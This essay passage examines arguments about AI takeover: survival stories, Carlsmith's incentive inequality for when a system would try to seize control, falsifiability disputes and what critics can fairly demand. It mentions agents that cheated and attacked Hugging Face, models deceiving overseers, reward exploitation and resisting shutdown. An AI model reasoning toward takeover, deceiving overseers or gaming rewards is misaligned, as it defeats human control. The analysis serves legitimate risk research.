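Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the demand for a story around. They ask sceptics to explain how humanity survives, and they describe four ways it might:

- scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research;
- powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity;
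- people reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy it.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail. If each had a 50% chance of working after the ones before it had failed, the chance of destruction would be about 6%. Cappelen and his colleagues argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. That depends on what counts as significant. To get the risk below 1%, each protection needs just over a 68% chance of working, which doesn't seem outrageous. That figure is harder to defend for the last protection, though, because a world where the first three had failed would probably be bad at the fourth.

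They also define survival broadly. They look thousands of years ahead, and they count humanity as having survived even a takeover in which AI systems have political control but leave people largely free in their private lives. Still, turning the question around is fair to a sceptic who claims that takeover is nearly impossible, since that is a forecast too. It is less fair to someone like Gary Marcus, who only says that nobody has shown him a convincing scenario.

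### When takeover is not easy

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith points out that many older arguments, including Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, assume that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success and by a wide variety of methods. On that assumption, it hardly matters if a warning leaves out the route to takeover, because a system blocked from one route can use another.

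Carlsmith lists what else has to be true before a system would rationally try to take over:

- **Agency.** The system makes plans, follows them consistently, and includes takeover among the options it considers.
- **Goals.** It cares about results in the world over a long enough period. A system that only wants to deliver a coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that takes a year.
- **Incentives.** Trying to take over looks better to it than its best peaceful alternative.

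The third condition can be simplified to an inequality. Let *p* be the system's chance of success, and let *S*, *F* and *B* be the values it places on a successful takeover, a failed attempt and the best peaceful alternative. It has a reason to try if

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *B*.

Suppose *S* is 100, *F* is 0 and *B* is 90, so cooperating is worth almost as much to the system as succeeding. If it is 99% sure of success, it will still try, for a small gain. If its chance is 50%, it will cooperate. The developer can make an attempt even less attractive by treating cooperative systems better or by making failed attempts worse for the system. Neither change would do much to deter a system that was certain to win.

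An AI's inhibitions also matter more when it has few routes to takeover. A system trained not to lie or kill may still find a route that technically breaks neither rule if it has a hundred to choose from. If every route involves hacking a data centre or deceiving its overseers, training it not to do those things might be enough, even if the training is imprecise. Carlsmith accepts that systems able to take over easily may arrive eventually. But weaker systems will probably come first, and if they cooperate, people could use them to improve security and safety research.

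This makes the missing route a more serious fault than the chess reply suggests. A storyteller who leaves out the route has to show that takeover would be easy, which takes as much argument as describing one route. Carlsmith also assumes that a system judges its chances reasonably well, but real systems may not. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without improving their test scores, and a later system might similarly attempt a takeover it had little chance of completing.

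### Why people rarely write detailed stories

Before the detailed scenarios of 2025 appeared, Paul Christiano suggested several reasons why there were so few concrete accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe. Any concrete story is almost certainly wrong, so people doubt that it is useful and write something vaguer. It isn't clear what anyone would do with the story, and most researchers have projects they find more promising. Somebody with the right background will spot an obvious mistake in any story written in a reasonable amount of time, which is demoralising, especially if readers reject the author's whole view because of it. Writing a good story is also slow and hard. And many of the people most interested in the future of AI expected a very fast takeoff, which leaves less to describe.

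Arithmetic supports the first reason. If a story has thirty independent details, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 4%. The outcome it describes could still be likely, because other paths might lead there. A critic who finds one wrong date in *AI 2027* has therefore learned little about whether takeover is possible.

For the reasons Christiano gives, people would have written few detailed stories even if suitable builders were easy to find, as the five American developers were. The lack of stories is therefore weaker evidence that there are no such builders. Christiano's last reason helps defenders of the warning less. If writers left out the middle of the story because they expected it to be over very quickly, they were assuming a fast takeoff, which critics such as Hanson reject.

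Even a story that turns out to be wrong can help people choose between policies. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one kind of disaster can make another more likely. Letting only the government and a few trusted companies use the best models might keep them away from terrorists, but it would also help a small group seize power. Giving more people access, and more information about what AI companies and governments do with their systems, would make seizing power harder but might help terrorists. A warning that leaves out who takes over doesn't help a legislator choose between these policies.

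### Claims that fit any evidence

A warning without details can also be hard to test. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They ask only for predictions about the systems that would come before a hostile superintelligence, so that people can check the theory while there is still time. Without such predictions, they argue, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that in practice no observation could count against it.

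Barnett and his co-authors' main example is friendly behaviour. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch a system plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training makes a model act friendly whatever its real goals are, so its friendliness is weak evidence of those goals. Barnett and his co-authors answer that one could be equally suspicious of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. He might be planning to poison everybody, they argue, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

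Probability theory makes the dispute clearer. An observation changes the odds between two theories by the ratio

(chance of the observation if the first theory is true) ÷ (chance of it if the second is true).

If a poisoner and a generous colleague are equally likely to bring cookies, the ratio is 1 and the cookies are no evidence either way. If one colleague in a million is a poisoner, the chance that a colleague who brings cookies is one is still one in a million. People know that poisoners are rare because they have known many colleagues. There is no such record for AI far more capable than people, so the cookie example has the same weakness as the chess example. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the Mechanize essay, accepts that the arguments for doom are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but says this doesn't make them wrong. A person's estimate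 then depends largely on where they started and how far they trust theory over observation.

In *Mechanize Work’s essay on unfalsifiable doom*, S.K. replies that no existing model could survive without people or take over. A model would therefore gain nothing by trying, and both sides should expect to see no attempts. S.K. also disputes the claim that the known misbehaviour of chatbots is human rather than alien. Yudkowsky and Soares had cited cases such as Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and Barnett and his co-authors had answered that antisemitism is all too human. S.K. points to GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which is harder to explain as a human drive.

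Other defenders say that whether a warning is falsifiable depends on which view it is compared with. Someone who warned that a fire would grow predicted better than everyone who said it would go out. If the critics now agree that the fire is growing, but say that it won't burn the dog in the room, neither side can point to a failed prediction. These defenders say that people worried about AI were similarly right that general-purpose AI would arrive sooner than most experts thought. Critics reply that others predicted this too, and that someone who forecasts an asteroid strike should at least be able to say where in the sky to look.

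A commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* showed that researchers had seen AI systems exploit flaws in their goals before Yudkowsky wrote about it, though some readers also credit him with predicting this behaviour. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a target and lost nothing for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Predicting more of this behaviour was reasonable, but it didn't require a theory of takeover.

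Later in the same discussion, two people tried to settle their disagreement with a bet. A pessimist who wins an ordinary bet on this may be dead before he can collect, so the sceptic offered to pay the pessimist $1,000 at once and to receive $2,000, increased in line with world share prices, at the end of 2034. A pessimist who could invest the money at the same rate would come out ahead, on average, if he thought the chance of having to repay was below 50%. They had not agreed on final terms. The bet would show whether each believed his own numbers, but it wouldn't test the theory early enough to help anyone. The pessimist also expected money to lose its value if AI brought limitless abundance, so even his winning wouldn't show that a takeover had happened.

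More usefully, Barnett and his co-authors compare AI systems with Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which the systems can resist control in some circumstances and people can observe and correct problems. S.K. answers with *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain improves its models step by step and still fails to notice that Agent-3 is misaligned. That is a story, but OpenAI's mistakes before the Hugging Face attack make it more believable. The agents' cheating is also the kind of behaviour that the Mechanize essay calls one of the most plausible risks.

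### What critics can fairly ask for

Nielsen compares the debate with early climate science. Leading scientists such as Arrhenius and Ångström disagreed about whether humans could warm the planet because they trusted different simple models, and satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen thinks arguments about superintelligence are still at the simple-model stage, and he offers his own scenarios as a way to examine arguments, not as proof. It would be unreasonable to demand the precision of a modern climate forecast, but even Arrhenius could name a specific cause, carbon dioxide.

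The equivalent for AI is a builder. The storyteller needn't name a company, but should say whether the builder is a start-up, a frontier developer or a state, how much compute it has and how far ahead it is. People can check these details against real organisations today. Someone who expects many builders to lose control of their systems together should say so and explain why those systems wouldn't keep one another in check.

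Critics can also ask for **capability thresholds**, the things a system must be able to do before the story can happen. Examples include keeping itself running after its developer tries to switch it off and doing nearly all of its developer's research. "Much smarter than humans" is too vague, because nobody could tell from a test whether a system had reached it.

The third fair demand is for **observable signs**, which people are more likely to see if the story is coming true than if it is not. A story about one company racing ahead implies that gaps between developers should lengthen as AI does more of the research. If AI came to do most of the research and the typical gap was still about ten weeks, believers in that story should become less confident. A story about gradual loss of control implies that companies and governments will find it harder each year to work without their AI systems.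 They could test this by switching some of those systems off for a week.

A critic can't reasonably insist on knowing which software flaw a superintelligent system would exploit, which official it would deceive or which weapon it would use. A casual chess player can't say which moves Carlsen would use to beat her either, but she does know who her opponent is, how strong he is and how many pieces he starts with.
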